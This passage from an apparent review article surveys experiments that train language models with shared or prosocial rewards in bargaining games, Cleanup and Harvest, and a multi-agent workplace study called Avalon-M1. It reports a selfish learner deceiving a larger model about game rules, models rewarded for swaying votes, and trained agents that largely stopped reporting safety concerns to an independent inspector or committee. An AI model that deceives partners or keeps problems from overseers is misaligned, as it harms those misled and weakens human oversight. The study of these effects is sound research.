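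Further tests showed how much the models relied on the format of the prompt. When Tennant and colleagues kept the training labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model kept choosing action2, which now meant cooperation. This made it look very moral, while the models trained on moral rewards looked worse. Reversing the rows and columns of the payoff table also made the selfish model appear more cooperative than the moral ones.

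The models made similar choices when the prompt gave the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. But when they had to choose between cleaning a home shared with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean it, their answers were closer to random, though they still leaned in the direction of their training.

These experiments show that a simple reward can reliably change which action a small model picks, but they give little support for the stronger claim that the model came to care about welfare. The untrained model was also not a useful comparison, because it rarely gave a permitted answer, even when prompted to follow one of the moral values.

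Other researchers have varied the training material. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on example choices calculated from selfish and moral utility functions, so the model learned by imitation instead of from a reward. An and Du, in *MoralReason*, used reinforcement learning on written moral scenarios, aiming to get models to apply a moral framework to cases outside their training.

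### Sharing rewards in a bargaining game

Piche and colleagues designed Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game that is harder to solve by memorising a label. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends a message and then requests a number of coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them.

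The pair does best if both are honest and all the coins go to the player who values them more. Each player then averages 50 points per round over many rounds. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points. The helpful choice changes every round because the hands do.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on either its own payoff or the sum of both players' payoffs. The sum creates the same incentives as a prosocial weight of 0.5. They also tried Advantage Alignment, which changes the policy update but not the agents' rewards. It makes actions that help the partner more likely if the agent has recently done well, and less likely if the agent has done badly. The table shows average points per round over eight training runs.

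| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed payoffs | Summed payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed payoffs | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The summed reward worked almost perfectly when both agents had it, but a selfish partner could exploit an agent trained with it. Compared with a pair of prosocial agents, the selfish agent gained only 0.7 points per round, while its partner lost more than 32. If one treats the two trained policies as the choices in a payoff table, a prosocial weight of about 0.3 would be enough to make cooperation dominant. But as in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with that weight would still cooperate with a selfish partner.

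Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against exploitation. When a new selfish learner trained against one of these agents, now frozen, it learned to cooperate because cooperating earned more reward. A selfish learner trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, instead learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model family failed.

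### Language models in Cleanup and Harvest

Mao and Perrault got their small models to play at all by replacing single movements with a list of feasible tasks, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt. A program carried out the task each agent chose. All seven agents used the same language model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that could be trained separately. The agents learned from the group's total reward.

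The trained teams averaged between 60 and 106 apples per 150-step episode in Cleanup across four base models, with five runs each. In the run the researchers examined closely, three agents ate apples, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one barely moved. When all seven agents shared one adapter, they collected almost no apples, because a single policy couldn't maintain both roles.

In Harvest, an untrained model with the menu alone collected 77 apples per 400-step episode, and training raised this to 98. Training had a much larger effect on the orchard: the untrained agents destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while about 2.5 patches survived to the end with the trained agents. Roughly two of the trained agents harvested while the others waited, so restraint again came with an unequal division of the apples.

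Mao and Perrault did not train a comparison group on each agent's own reward, so the study can't show how much of this cooperation came from sharing the reward. It does show that rewarding language models for the group's total can produce specialists that do the work and receive nothing, a result already familiar from smaller networks.

Researchers have also begun to reward other social behaviour. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) based a training reward for groups of language models on a public goods game, with a multiplier for the shared task reward and a coefficient for cooperation. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models learned to sway other players' votes when they were explicitly rewarded for doing so. As with simpler agents, this influence does not necessarily help the players being swayed.

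A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no language model trained with a reputation reward. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied gossip among language models, but it prompted the models instead of training them.

### Shared rewards in ordinary work

The largest experiment on ordinary tasks is by Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, including software engineering, finance and scientific research. One copy of the model acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight other copies as specialists. Every agent learned from the organisation's total reward, and hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed brought an extra penalty.

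A specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10% of team runs early in training and almost 60% near the end. This change occurred during realistic work, but it doesn't require a general concern for others, because helping a teammate also benefits the helper when they share a reward and a deadline.

Zarov and colleagues then tested the model in social dilemmas that it had not trained on, at several points in the 200 training steps.

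| Test | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, share contributed | 81% at step 100 | 31% at step 150, 50–53% at the end |
| Same game with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Stag Hunt, share choosing the stag | 98% | 56% |
| Tokens spent on harming a rival team | 56% at step 50 | 10–12% at the end |

In the Stag Hunt, six of eight agents had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed. As training went on, the agents wrote more often about the safety of the guaranteed payoff but not more often about self-interest. This looks more like fear than greed, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice. Helping teammates at work had evidently not made the agents generally willing to trust others.

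The shared reward may also have encouraged agents to keep problems within the group. In simulated safety incidents, they still refused harmful actions, such as taking control from a human committee. But in the committee scenario, the share of runs in which they reported a concern to an independent inspector or petitioned the committee fell from 100% at step 50 to at most 7% from step 100 onwards. Reporting also fell sharply in a cyberattack scenario. In a third scenario, about an unsafe product, it fell and then recovered.

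The experiment can't establish that the shared reward caused any of these changes, because Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model as a single agent. It also doesn't test how a model learns to handle conflicting interests, because a shared reward removes them. According to *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), researchers use mixed-motive games to evaluate language models but not to train them.

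### Released models

According to Zarov and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a related reward to train a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They report that the company added a "collaboration bonus" and a penalty for delay to the reward for the team's result, but they do not explain how the bonus measures collaboration. The benchmark results in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cover abilities such as reasoning, coding and cybersecurity, so they can't show whether the bonus changed how agents treat one another.

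The bonus applies to agents working on the same task, so it is closer to rewarding teamwork than to inequity aversion or concern for strangers. There is no known report of a deployed model trained with a fairness, reputation or moral reward of the kinds tested in social dilemmas. But developers rarely publish their full training rewards, so such a model may exist.
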